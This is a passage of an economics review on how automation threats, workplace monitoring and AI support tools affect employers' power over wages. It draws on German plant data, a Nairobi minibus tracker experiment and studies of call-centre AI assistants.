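The model helps explain why unemployment and vacancies swing so much over the business cycle while real wages move little, which standard models struggle to do. This support is indirect, since other things also make wages slow to adjust. An earlier draft, *Robots or Workers?*, used the threat to explain weak American wage growth after the Great Recession. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Robots Are Hurting U.S. Workers' Wages, Regional Fed Study Finds*, the two economists' 2019 estimates implied that workers' share of national income, which had fallen from 63% in 2000 to 56%, would have been about 59.5% without automation. Automation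 would then account for half of the decline, but that half combines the effect of the threat with the effect of robots that firms did install.

### Markdowns in German plants

In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) looks for the effect in individual plants. German unions and employers' associations negotiate minimum pay by industry and region. Between 1998 and 2018, the share of workers covered by these agreements fell from 68% to 48% in western Germany and from 52% to 35% in eastern Germany.

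The markdowns come from production functions estimated on a survey of manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2018, with about 12,800 observations. In the average plant, workers received 79 cents of each additional euro they generated, a markdown of 21%. In the median plant they received 89 cents, a markdown of 11%. Some plants appear to pay workers more than they add, which could be measurement error. Among plants with a recorded location, the median markdown was 20% in the East and 15% in the West.

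Byambasuren also used surveys of what people do at work to classify workers as routine, nonroutine manual, or nonroutine cognitive. Robots mostly take over routine tasks, so the threat should fall mainly on routine workers.

### What exposure to robots did to markdowns

Like the study of American commuting zones, Byambasuren's study lacked long-run counts of local robots, so he estimated exposure from industry figures. He multiplied the yearly growth in robots per worker in the German car industry by the share of each district's jobs in that industry. Because carmakers may buy robots for reasons that also affect local pay, such as a surge in orders, he used only the part of the growth that he could predict from robot purchases in Spain, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Economists call such a predictor an instrument. He limited the analysis to car-industry robots because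 the instruments were too weak when he included every industry.

He then compared yearly changes in exposure with yearly changes in each district's markdown, controlling for trade, computer investment and the make-up of the workforce. The table shows the effect of one more car robot per thousand workers on the ratio of marginal revenue product to the wage. A rise of 0.01 in this ratio widens the markdown by about 0.6 percentage points. Economists usually treat an estimate as different from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

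| Workers | Effect on the ratio | Conventional standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, Germany | 0.0001 | 0.0035 | 0.0038 |
| All, East | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| All, West | −0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Routine, Germany | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Nonroutine manual, Germany | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Nonroutine cognitive, Germany | −0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Routine, East, low union coverage | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
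| Routine, East, high union coverage | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.046 |
| Routine, West, low union coverage | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.065 |
| Routine, West, high union coverage | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

The last four rows come from a version that uses only the four countries whose robot purchases best predict Germany's. The main version gives a similar figure, 0.05, for routine workers in eastern districts with low union coverage.

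The estimated effect of robots on the markdown for workers as a whole is close to zero and fairly precise. The average district gained about five car robots per thousand workers over the period. Even at the top of the plausible range, this increase would have widened the markdown by only about 2 percentage points. The effects in the East and West have opposite signs, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

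Only routine workers in the East show a clear positive effect, and only with conventional standard errors. These errors assume that whatever else affects one district is unrelated to what affects another. But two districts with many car workers get almost the same exposure by construction, and a slump in car sales hits both. Corrected errors allow for this. The effect is significant at the 1% level with conventional errors but not statistically distinguishable from zero with corrected ones. For example, in a version that assumes the same production function in the East and West, the estimate is 0.024, with a conventional error of 0.008 and a corrected error of 0.024.

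The effect in eastern districts with low union coverage holds up better. There, one more robot per thousand workers widens the markdown by about 3 percentage points, an estimate that is significant at the 1% level with conventional standard errors and at the 5% level with corrected ones. With corrected errors, it remains significant in four of six alternative versions, though two of those four have weak instruments. It loses significance when Byambasuren adds robots from other industries as a separate variable or replaces car robots with robots of all kinds. The estimates range from 0.023 to 0.109.

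There are other reasons for caution. The result rests on 527 of the 4,599 yearly observations of districts. Splitting the data by region, union coverage and type of work gives twelve groups, and if the twelve tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one looking significant at the 5% level by luck. Byambasuren had reasons to expect the effect in this group, since eastern workers have fewer employers to choose from and are reluctant to move west. But he reports that the effects are generally insignificant until he combines all three splits. The corrected errors may also be unreliable, because the correction works best with many industries and this design follows one industry for about twenty years. For workers as a whole, adding one control for computer investment cuts the corrected error from 0.024 to 0.004.

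### Was it the threat?

Byambasuren argues that the effect comes from the threat of robots, because exposure did not predict how many robots local plants had installed. Only 7% of manufacturing plants used any robots in 2018, and controlling for installed robots barely changed his estimates.

This test is weak because plants reported their robots only for 2014 to 2018, but the effect on markdowns appeared almost entirely before 2009. Between 2014 and 2018, there was no significant effect on routine workers for installed robots to explain. The link between exposure and installed robots is also imprecisely estimated. For car robots, the estimate in Byambasuren's appendix is 1.1 with a standard error of 1.6, which is compatible with no link or with one installed robot for every robot predicted.

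The employment results are also a problem for the threat explanation. In his bargaining model, the threat changes pay but not employment. In his plant-level results, however, robot exposure reduced routine employment, mainly in eastern districts with low union coverage, which is where the markdown widened. Some of employers' extra power may therefore have come from job losses, because laid-off workers competing for the same jobs make it easier for every local employer to hold down pay, including those that would never buy a robot.

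Wages also fell less than the bargaining explanation implies. A rise of 0.05 in the ratio means that routine workers' pay fell by roughly 4% relative to their marginal product, but their average wage in these districts fell by only about 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.9%. Most of the widening must therefore have come from a rise in their estimated marginal product. The threat of robots could still explain the wider gap if it stopped wages from rising with productivity. The gap could also come from an error in the production function, which may credit workers with output that came from new equipment.

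It is also unclear whether strong unions protect workers from these threats. Byambasuren suggests that workers with weak unions are easier to threaten. But in his model, as in the example of the $27 machine, a given threat costs workers more when their bargaining position is stronger. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, finds this pattern in American survey data. Wages were lower in occupations that were easier to automate, even where firms had not adopted the technology, and the effect was larger where unions were stronger. Experience also raised wages less in these occupations. Strong unions could still protect German workers by preventing employers from carrying out the threat, for example through job guarantees, but neither Byambasuren's model nor Arnoud's includes this.

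The effect on pay may also depend on how workers bargain. If routine and nonroutine workers bargain separately, Byambasuren's model predicts that the threat of robots lowers routine workers' pay and raises nonroutine workers' pay, because nonroutine workers can bargain for some of the money the firm saves on routine workers. If one union bargains for everyone, the model predicts that pay falls for both groups. His estimates fit separate bargaining somewhat better, but he cannot test this explanation because he has no data on which workers each union represented.

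### Two facts that don't fit

Routine workers had the smallest markdowns, but they should have had the largest if the threat of robots were a major source of employer power. On average, employers kept 23% of what routine workers added, compared with 38% for nonroutine cognitive workers and 50% for nonroutine manual workers. Education made a larger difference, with markdowns of 55% for workers without vocational training or a degree and 20% for the rest. These differences do not rule out an effect of the threat, because workers who already get most of what they add have the most to lose, but they do mean that something other than robots mostly determines whom German employers underpay.

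Byambasuren's estimates also show employers' power over wages falling overall. The aggregate markdown for German manufacturing fell from 1997, levelled off between 2000 and 2008, and fell sharply after 2009 as wages rose, especially for the lowest paid. So if robots strengthened some employers, other forces outweighed them. But Mertens's estimates for Germany rose over largely the same years. Both economists used production functions, so their disagreement is a reason to be wary of small effects estimated this way.

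### Computers in American and French plants

The American evidence shows a much larger rise in employer power. Kirov and Traina (2023), in *Labor Market Power and Technological Change in US Manufacturing*, estimate that the markdown on production workers was about zero from 1972 until 1990, then rose to about 17% by the end of the 1990s and 50% by 2014. The estimated marginal revenue product rose to about $46 an hour by 2014, while the average wage rose to only $21.

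The ratio of marginal product to pay was about 1% higher at plants that spent 10% more on computers per worker, and the same was true of communications equipment. Kirov and Traina suggest that technology gave firms a credible alternative to their workers, or that new technology requires scarce skills, which makes it more expensive for a firm to expand its workforce. They call their evidence associative, and more productive plants may buy more computers. Industries where union membership fell by 10 percentage points more between 1990 and 2010 had a 17% larger rise in the ratio, which could reflect weaker unions whether or not technology threatened workers' jobs.

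A bigger worry is that automation can bias estimates of production functions. Between 1972 and 2014, American factories' spending on materials rose from about 4 times to about 10 times their spending on production workers. Kirov and Traina find that labour's contribution to output relative to that of materials hardly changed, so they attribute the rise to employer power. But if 1% more production labour raised output by 0.14% in 1972 and only 0.06% in 2014, there would have been no markdown in either year. They think a decline that large is unlikely, but they fit a single production function to each industry for all 42 years. The function allows labour's contribution to vary with a plant's mix of inputs, but it captures little of any change that new technology causes for a given mix.

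The link is weaker in France. Byambasuren reports that Mengano (2023) found that workers at French manufacturing firms that used information technology had slightly less bargaining power than workers at firms that didn't, but the difference was not strongly significant.

### How a threat from AI would differ

An employer who could give an accountant's work to an AI system would gain the same advantage in pay talks as one who could buy a robot. The accountant's pay could suffer before the firm adopted any AI, so comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would miss part of the effect.

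But AI may be so cheap that employers replace workers instead of using the threat of replacement to lower their pay. The $27 machine lowered pay because it cost more than the worker's $18 alternative and less than the $30 she added. Software that did her whole job for $2 an hour would replace her. A lasting threat is more likely where the full cost of AI is close to her wage, because someone has to check its imperfect work or because switching is expensive.

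AI could also reach many more employers at once. German robots were mostly in car plants, so a welder could look for work in an industry with few robots. But an accountant's other potential employers could buy the same software as her current one. If that cut her alternative from $18 to $16, the $27 machine would leave her with $21.50 instead of $22.50. The German results are a poor guide to the size of such effects, because AI can do many nonroutine cognitive tasks that robots could not.

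The size of the threat also depends on what each side believes the technology can do. A union can visit a factory that already uses a robot and see what it does. It is harder to judge whether software could do most of an accountant's job, so an employer may be able to bluff workers into giving up a raise.

Fear of replacement can also raise pay. Byambasuren cites research by Cavounidis and colleagues (2023) on American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, in the early 1900s. Motor trucks were about to replace them, so young people avoided the trade and employers had to pay new entrants more.

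## Vehicle trackers and other workplace monitoring

A firm that cannot see how hard people work often pays more than it needs to fill its jobs, so that workers have something to lose if it catches them slacking. Vehicle trackers, recorded phone calls and software that scores each task make effort easier to see, and AI extends this to calls and documents that a supervisor once had to check in person. In theory, better monitoring lets firms stop paying this extra even if workers can change jobs as easily as before. In a field experiment on minibuses in Nairobi, daily pay hardly changed, but drivers worked longer days.

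### Extra pay to secure effort

Economists call pay of this kind an efficiency wage. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, assume that each worker either works or shirks, in which case she draws the wage but produces nothing. Working takes effort that she would pay e dollars an hour to avoid. The firm catches shirkers at a rate of q a year and fires them, so a shirker is caught after two years on average if q is 0.5 and after six months if q is 2. Workers also lose their jobs for other reasons at rate b and discount the future at rate r.

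A shirker saves e but runs the extra risk q of losing the job. She will work only if q times the value of keeping the job is at least e. If being out of the job is worth v dollars an hour to her, the job makes her w − e − v an hour better off. She will lose it eventually and cares less about later years, so the total value of keeping it is (w − e − v)/(r + b). Multiplying this by q and requiring the result to be at least e gives the no-shirking condition:

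w ≥ v + e + e(r + b)/q

Suppose v is $15, e is $4 and r + b is 0.2. She needs at least $19 to take the job. If q is 0.5, the firm has to pay her $20.60 to make her work, which includes a worker rent of $1.60. If a tracker raises q to 2, the firm only has to pay her $19.40. She loses $1.20 an hour, or about 6% of her pay, even though her other options are no worse and η need not have changed.

Better monitoring cannot push her pay below $19, so she can lose at most the $1.60 premium. The premium is larger in jobs that people do not expect to keep, because they lose less by being fired. If r + b were 0.5, the firm would pay $23 with a q of 0.5 and $20 with a q of 2.

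Pay changes less if every firm installs trackers, because firms that can pay less hire more people, unemployment falls, and a worker who loses her job finds another sooner, which raises v. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, firms hire until the last worker adds exactly what she earns, so the markdown is zero before and after the trackers are installed, even though workers can lose rent to their employers.

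It is hard to show that firms pay efficiency wages. Acemoglu (2024), in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lecture 6*, lists two of the more direct tests. Krueger found that company-owned fast-food restaurants, where managers probably watch staff less closely than a franchise owner would, paid more than franchised ones. Cappelli and Chauvin studied a carmaker that paid the same wage at all its plants, and found fewer disciplinary dismissals where that wage was further above local pay. Both results fit the theory, but company-owned restaurants may also recruit better staff, and plants in low-wage areas may have more applicants to choose from. More recently, Emanuel and Harrington studied a warehouse company and found that productivity rose and quits fell when it raised its starting wage.

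### When the firm also has monopsony power

Caldwell and colleagues combine efficiency wages with monopsony. In their model, a firm posts one wage for workers whose outside options differ. Each worker makes an effort only if the wage exceeds her outside option by at least c/P, where c is the cost of effort and P is the chance that the firm catches a shirker. The effect of monitoring on pay depends on whether the firm can tell in advance who would shirk.

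If it can, it hires only people who will work, and the wage is

w = η/(1+η) × A + (c/P)/(1+η)

Suppose each worker adds $30, η is 2 and c is $1.20. If the firm catches 40% of shirkers, c/P is $3 and the wage is $21, a dollar more than under the ordinary wage rule. If a tracker doubles the share caught to 80%, c/P falls to $1.50 and the wage to $20.50. The markdown widens from 30% to about 32%, while η stays at 2. Employment rises by about 11%, because the firm can now rely on people with outside options of up to $19 not to shirk, up from $18.

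Suppose instead that the firm cannot tell applicants apart and hires everyone who accepts its wage. Some of them have other options nearly as good, so they shirk because they have little to lose. Under the same assumptions, the firm pays only about $16.30, and a third of its staff do no work. It has little reason to offer more because a raise mostly attracts people with good alternatives, who are also the most likely to shirk. In this case, a tracker that doubles P raises the wage to about $18.40 and the share of staff who work to 84%.

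So when effort is hard to check, that can either protect workers from monopsony power or make its effects worse, and better monitoring reverses whichever effect it has. The second example depends on every unit of work being worth the same to the firm. In Caldwell and colleagues' own illustration, each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and a firm that cannot tell applicants apart pays more than the wage rule gives.

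If it is hard enough to get workers to put in effort, the firm pays so much that it has more applicants than jobs. Its employment then depends on how many people it wants to hire, so the response of its headcount to the wage no longer measures η. Quits and applications are better measures because workers decide whether to quit or apply.

### Power-biased technological change

Economists worried that monitoring would hold down the pay of low-wage workers long before large language models existed. Skott and Guy (2007), in *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, use the example of truck drivers. Before the 1980s, an employer usually had only a vague idea of where a truck was. Satellite tracking later showed employers its location and how the engine was running. The job required the same skills, but drivers could take less advantage of slack in the schedule, and employers could use the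 data to remove it.

Their model has two equally skilled groups of workers, and firms become better at monitoring only one of them. The table shows the simulated effects of moving from the weakest to the strongest monitoring.

| How easily firms can substitute one group for the other | Effort of monitored workers | Pay of monitored workers | Pay of the other group | Unemployment among monitored workers |
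|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily (elasticity of 1) | +60% | +29% | +33% | 21% to 18% |
| Less easily (0.5) | +53% | +4% | +51% | 21% to 19% |
| Hardly at all (0.09) | +36% | −43% | +82% | 21% to 25% |

Monitored workers work harder in every case, and whether they gain depends on how useful the extra effort is. If a warehouse needs one planner for every ten packers, faster packing soon leaves it short of planners, which makes the packers' work less valuable and the planners' work more valuable. Skott and Guy think that the two groups are hard to substitute for each other in practice, so the lower rows are more realistic. They note that the middle case broadly resembles how low-paid workers fared in the United States and Britain, though they do not claim that monitoring explains all of it.

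They use "power" to mean a worker's room to choose her own effort. The firms in their model pay each worker exactly what the last worker hired adds, so the markdown is zero throughout. Monitored workers' pay falls in the last row because their work is worth less. Skott (2023), in *Earnings Inequality, Power Bias, and Mismatch*, extends the argument to executive pay. He argues that the same technologies made firms' fortunes more volatile, which made it harder for owners to judge top managers and helped to raise their pay.

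### Trackers in Nairobi's minibuses

Most people who use public transport in Nairobi ride in privately owned minibuses called matatus. The owner hires a driver by the day and sets a revenue target of about $31. The driver hands over the target and keeps what is left, which averaged about $9.60 a day before the study. If he falls short, the owner may not hire him again. The owner pays for repairs, so a driver has good reason to avoid traffic jams by taking bumpy unlicensed routes that wear out the vehicle.

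*Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) reports an experiment in which the researchers fitted trackers to 255 of these minibuses, each belonging to an owner with no other minibus. An earlier draft, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), describes the design. For six months, 126 randomly chosen owners could see the tracker's data on a phone app, and the other 129 could not. The app showed the vehicle's location, its mileage, the hours its engine had been on, and alerts for speeding and sharp braking. The researchers told all the drivers about the tracker but not whether the owner could see the data, so any difference between the groups came from what owners did with the data.

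By the sixth month, minibuses whose owners had the app were running almost an hour and a half longer than their usual 14 hours a day. They also stayed closer to their licensed routes. Total fare revenue did not change much, because the longer hours made up for the lost shortcuts. *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies*, UC Santa Cruz's summary of the published results, reports that repair costs fell by about 45%, profits had risen by almost 14% by the fourth month, and owners lowered the daily target by about 5%. In the 2021 draft, the fall in the target was not statistically significant.

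In the 2021 draft, drivers took home about 23 cents a day more, a rise of roughly 2%, but worked about 10% more hours, so their hourly pay probably fell by several percent. Kelley, in *Bad incentives put the brakes on firm growth*, had reported from an earlier version that hourly pay stayed the same. Kelley also found that drivers' under-reporting of their takings fell by about a dollar a day. The app did not show fares, but it gave owners a better idea of what a day's driving should earn.

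The no-shirking condition can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, raising q from 0.5 to 2 cut pay to $19.40, assuming the job demanded the same effort. If the firm also uses the tracker to demand more effort, raising e from $4 to $5, the wage is $20.50, only 10 cents below the original wage. The worker's rent falls from $1.60 to 50 cents, but a study of wages would show almost no change. In Nairobi, drivers produced more value than before, counting the lower repair bills, but earned about the same, so owners kept a larger share.

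To estimate what the change cost drivers, Kelley and colleagues fitted a model of the contract to the 2021 draft's data. They estimated that before monitoring, the job was worth $442 more to a driver than his next best option, a difference equal to about 46 days' take-home pay. Monitoring cut that difference by $31, or 7%, and raised the contract's value to the owner by $41, so the driver's loss equaled about three-quarters of the owner's gain.

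The $31 figure is uncertain. Kelley and colleagues chose the driver's cost of effort to match only the observed change in the daily target. When they also matched the changes in profit and pay, drivers came out better off. But that result requires that drivers found the new way of working 9% less unpleasant despite the longer hours, which Kelley and colleagues consider unlikely.

In the survey after the study, 98% of the drivers who replied preferred driving with a tracker, according to UC Santa Cruz. Careful drivers had previously struggled to convince suspicious owners that they were doing a good job. But only 60% of drivers replied, and by then the control owners had also had access to the data, so the survey could not compare the two groups. In the 2021 draft, nearly three quarters of those who replied said their relationship with the owner had not changed, a quarter said it had improved,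 and 3% said it had worsened.

The experiment did not measure η. It also reached only a small part of Nairobi's roughly 15,000 minibuses, so a driver who disliked his owner's app could look for an owner without one. If all owners had the app, drivers would not have that option and could lose more than the 7%. But the 2021 draft found that owners with the app had 11% more vehicles by the end of the study, and a growing business needs more drivers.

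### On-board computers in American trucks

Monitoring can also change whether drivers work for themselves. American trucking firms began fitting computers that recorded how drivers used their trucks. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that drivers became less likely to own their trucks as these computers spread, especially on long hauls.

A driver who owns his truck looks after it because he pays for the damage. But he can also bargain with the company for more money or better loads, and may spend time on this instead of driving. A company that can see how he drives no longer needs him to own the truck to make him careful, so it can own the truck and employ him. An earlier version of the study, by Baker and Hubbard (2000), also found that employed drivers with computers drove better than those without them. The Nairobi experiment found no similar change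 in ownership, perhaps because six months was too short or because the app could not show how much money a driver had collected.

These results do not establish whether drivers' pay fell. A driver who owns his truck can take it to another company, which gives him a bargaining advantage over a driver who doesn't. But a driver who doesn't own a truck can enter the trade without borrowing money to buy one, and he can leave a bad employer without having to sell anything. Losing ownership of the truck could therefore raise or lower η.

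### Who can see the records

Monitoring can increase monopsony power when only the current employer has the records. Suppose half of all drivers are careful and produce $30 of value an hour, while the other half are careless and produce $20. If nobody can tell them apart and firms compete hard for drivers, everyone earns about $25. If one firm then installs trackers, it alone learns which of its drivers are careful.

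A rival that offers these drivers $24 will mostly attract careless ones, because the firm will match the offer for a careful driver and let a careless one go. If only a quarter of the drivers the rival can hire are careful, an average recruit adds $22.50, so the rival will offer no more than that. The firm can then keep its careful drivers for $22.50, a markdown of 25%. It would once have lost these drivers if it had cut their pay from $25, but now it keeps them all. Unlike the loss of an efficiency wage, this pay cut happens because the workers' outside options have become worse.

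Records that drivers could take with them would have the opposite effect. Rivals could see who was careful and would offer those drivers up to $30. Careless drivers would lose, since nobody would pay them more than $20. Making the records optional would not protect careless drivers for long, because employers would suspect that anyone who refused to show a record was careless.

Workers would also lose more by being fired if their records were portable. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are identical, so the next employer doesn't hold a firing against them. In the first example, with q at 0.5, the threat of dismissal works only if losing the job costs the worker the equivalent of $8 an hour for a year. If a bad record cost her that much in later jobs, the firm could get the same effort at $19 an hour, with no premium. A portable record could therefore bring a good worker better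 offers from rivals while also letting her employer pay less to keep her working hard. The better offers are likely to matter more for someone with an excellent record, while the harsher punishment is likely to matter more for someone whose record depends on luck, such as a driver with a badly maintained van.

Firms and regulators can choose between these arrangements. Houeix (2026) points out that when a firm turns daily work into digital records, someone decides who sees them, in how much detail and when. The Nairobi app gave the data to vehicle owners. This could help a careful driver win the trust of the owner he drove for, but it would have done little to persuade another owner to hire him.

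### Monitoring across the European Union

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work, set its pace or score workers. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) studied it with AIM-WORK, a survey of working people in all 27 EU countries. People whose employers used these tools had less autonomy, found it harder to take breaks and reported more stress. The links with lower discretion and more intense work were strongest for tools that dictate how people do a task or how fast they work, and people subject to several tools at once tended to fare worse.

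These are correlations, and employers may be more likely to use such software in jobs that were already stressful and closely supervised. They fit the Nairobi result that monitoring affects how hard people work. The correlations also differed a great deal between countries, which suggests that national institutions, including legal limits on monitoring, matter.

The analysis covers working conditions and does not measure markdowns, so it cannot show whether employers kept the gains from the harder work. To find out whether η has changed, researchers would need to know how readily monitored workers quit when their pay falls behind what other firms offer, and whether those firms can see the workers' monitoring records. They would also need to know whether the employer uses the records to set each worker's pay separately, as ride-hailing platforms can.

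## AI assistants in customer support

Customer support centres keep recordings or transcripts of most conversations. Employers can use them to check how hard agents work, and also to train software on the best agents' conversations so that it can advise everyone else on what to say next. This standardises the job, so an employer can replace any one agent more easily. It may also let an agent do the job well for more employers, which would weaken each employer's hold on her. No study found so far measures η before and after a company introduces such a tool, so the evidence on which effect is larger is indirect.

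### A tool trained on the best agents

The founding study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American company that sells software to small businesses. About 89% of them worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes, and agents spent most of it working out what was wrong.

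The assistant was a version of GPT-3, an early large language model, trained further on the company's chats, with extra weight on chats by top-performing agents. It gave agents suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average followed 38% of them.

Agents got the tool at different times because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget was limited. In the average team, the share of agents with the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in agents' results after they got the tool with changes among agents who did not have it yet. Managers chose who went first, so they may have favoured agents who were already improving. But the estimated gain was larger when the researchers used the date the tool first reached an agent's team instead of the date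 she got it herself.

Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues an hour. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth had no measurable gain and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a similar pattern. Weaker agents' customer ratings improved most, while the top fifth received lower ratings and more of their customers had to contact support again.

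### Cheaper to replace

Suppose replacing an agent costs a company $6,000 in recruitment, training and the new person's slow first months. The agent can use this in pay talks, since the company would rather pay her a bit more than lose her. If she wins half of the replacement cost, she gets $3,000 more than she otherwise would. If the AI assistant cuts that cost to $3,000, she gets only $1,500 more.

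Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year and that replacing one costs an American firm $10,000 to $20,000. At that rate, the average agent stays about 20 months, so a $1,500 loss spread over that time costs her roughly 45 cents an hour. This is a loss of worker rent, which can occur without a change in η.

Companies that don't negotiate have a similar reason to pay less. If a company has 100 agents, 60 of whom leave each year, and a 1% raise reduces departures by 1.5%, the raise prevents 0.9 departures a year. That saves $5,400 if each departure costs the company $6,000, but only $2,700 if each costs $3,000.

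The tool reduced the output a company loses when it replaces an agent, by an amount that depends on who leaves. Assuming that new agents improve steadily and spend 160 hours a month on chats, a company replacing someone who resolves 2.5 issues an hour loses about 500 resolved issues without the tool and 110 with it, a reduction of roughly three quarters. But recruits who had the tool from the start were resolving more than 3 issues an hour after five months. The company loses about 390 resolved issues when it replaces one of them, so the reduction is closer to a fifth.

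### Why fewer agents left

Among agents with less than six months' experience, the departure rate was about 10 percentage points lower with the tool than the 25% rate without it. This is weaker evidence than the productivity result because an agent leaves only once, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare the same agent before and after getting the tool. Managers may also have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

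η depends on how strongly departures respond to pay, so a drop in departures doesn't show that η fell. The job also became more pleasant. Customers wrote to agents in a noticeably friendlier tone, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. People will stay in a more pleasant job for less money, so the company could eventually offset some of this improvement with lower pay.

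Agents may also have stayed because they earned more. Managers said that bonuses for speed and resolved issues made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, and thought the tool had probably raised those bonuses. They also warned that companies usually raise the targets when too many agents meet them, in which case agents would resolve more issues for the same money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no pay data to check whether agents earned more. Software that judges agents can also affect their bonuses. Union representatives in British call centres say that AI scores of a caller's or agent's mood can change variable pay by up to 40%, according to Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*.

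### Skills that agents can take elsewhere

The more hopeful prediction is that the tool gives agents more employers to choose from. In a simple model where workers differ in which employers they like, a firm's η might be

η = 4 × (1 − the firm's share of the market)

A large firm has a lower η because it already employs many of the people a raise might attract. With four equal employers, η is 3 and the markdown is 25%. If the tool makes an agent's skill usable at eight equal employers, η is 3.5 and the markdown falls to 22%. The pay of an agent who adds $18 an hour would then rise from $13.50 to $14. That 50-cent gain is about what she lost to cheaper replacement in the earlier example.

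Workers gain much less from additional employers where there are already many. Going from 40 employers to 80 narrows the wage markdown only from 20.4% to 20.2%. A wider choice of employers would therefore matter more in a town with a few call centres than in Manila.

It also requires that other employers value what the agent can do. Economists distinguish general skills, which are useful to many employers, from firm-specific skills, which are useful only to the current one. Gary Becker argued in 1962 that competitive firms would not pay for general training, because a trained worker could get her full value elsewhere. As Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) explain in *Managing the Human Fallback*, workers would pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages during training, whereas firms and workers would share the cost of firm-specific training.

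Monopsony power changes Becker's result. With η at 3, general training that lets an agent add $3 more an hour raises her pay by $2.25, so the firm keeps 75 cents and has some reason to pay for the training. It has a stronger reason to invest in something she cannot take to another employer.

The productivity a worker gains from a company's own AI system is mostly tied to that company. The support assistant was trained on one company's chats about that company's products, and an agent can't take it with her when she leaves. If it raises the value of her work from $18 to $20.70, her work is still worth only $18 to a rival without the tool. She gets part of the extra $2.70 only if she can bargain for it or if the company has to raise pay to hire more people. With an assistant that every employer can license, she would be as productive at her next job, but so would everyone else who applied.

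Agents kept some of the benefit when the assistant broke down. Those who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. The gain grew with months of use and appeared only among agents who had followed its suggestions closely. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are noisy. Learning to ask better questions at the start of a chat would help an agent at other companies much more than learning the quirks of one payroll program. Data from one company can't show how much of each they learned.

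AI can also erode portable skills. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors became worse at finding growths during colonoscopies without AI after using it routinely, with their detection rate falling from 28.4% to 22.4%. A worker who loses skills this way is worth less to employers without the software, so she has a weaker outside option.

In Singh and colleagues' model, firms decide how much to involve workers in tasks that AI does better. Involving them lowers output today but builds their skills. If workers cannot change employers, a firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can change employers and pay scales are standardised, firms may compete for the most skilled by offering them more chance to learn. The beginners who gained most from the support assistant might then get the least help in building their own skills.

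### Which tasks the software takes over

The effect on pay also depends on whether the software takes over a job's expert tasks or its simple ones. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that removing the expert tasks lowers pay but opens the job to more people, while removing the simple tasks raises pay and shuts some people out. Their main example is two American clerical jobs that both involved a lot of routine work computers could do.

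| Job | What computers mostly took over | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | More expert tasks, such as computing prices | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson scored the tasks in official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 by how rare and specialised their words were. If an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its real pay rose by about 2% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations. The number of tasks mattered separately, and occupations that gained 10% more tasks had about 3% higher real pay and 14% more employment.

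These results are mostly about the value of the work and who can do it. If more people qualify for a job, employers can fill more posts at each wage, and pay can fall without any change in η or the markdown. Autor and Thompson also couldn't say with confidence how much of the change in pay came from changes in who did the job and how much from changes in what the same people earned.

The support assistant appears to have taken over some of the expert part of the job. It helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom seen, and less with routine ones. By this argument, pay should fall and companies should hire less experienced people. A chatbot that answers the easy questions before a person gets involved should raise pay and lead companies to hire more experienced people. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a sales experiment of this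 kind, which randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents with or without a chatbot. The chatbot filtered out uninterested customers, and less skilled agents became slower because they were left with the difficult ones.

Neither prediction is much use if software can do the whole job. Autor and Thompson assume that every occupation keeps some simple tasks that machines can't do. Telephone operators were one of four occupations that did not fit the pattern, because their employment collapsed.

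### Hiring and jobs since then

Customer support seems to be moving from tools that advise agents to tools that answer customers. The software company Salesforce said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 support jobs and that the remaining 5,000 support workers would share their work with AI. An interviewee in the trade magazine *Contact Center Pipeline* (2026) reports that executives are finding it harder to hire because AI raises the skill required and leaves people with more complex work. That fits with AI taking over simple tasks, though it is only one interviewee's account of what executives say.

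Better data exist for software developers. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, used nearly all American online job advertisements. After ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior developers fell 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. Employers also asked for more experience within the same job titles. If AI had simply made beginners good substitutes for experienced staff, we would expect employers to ask for less experience.

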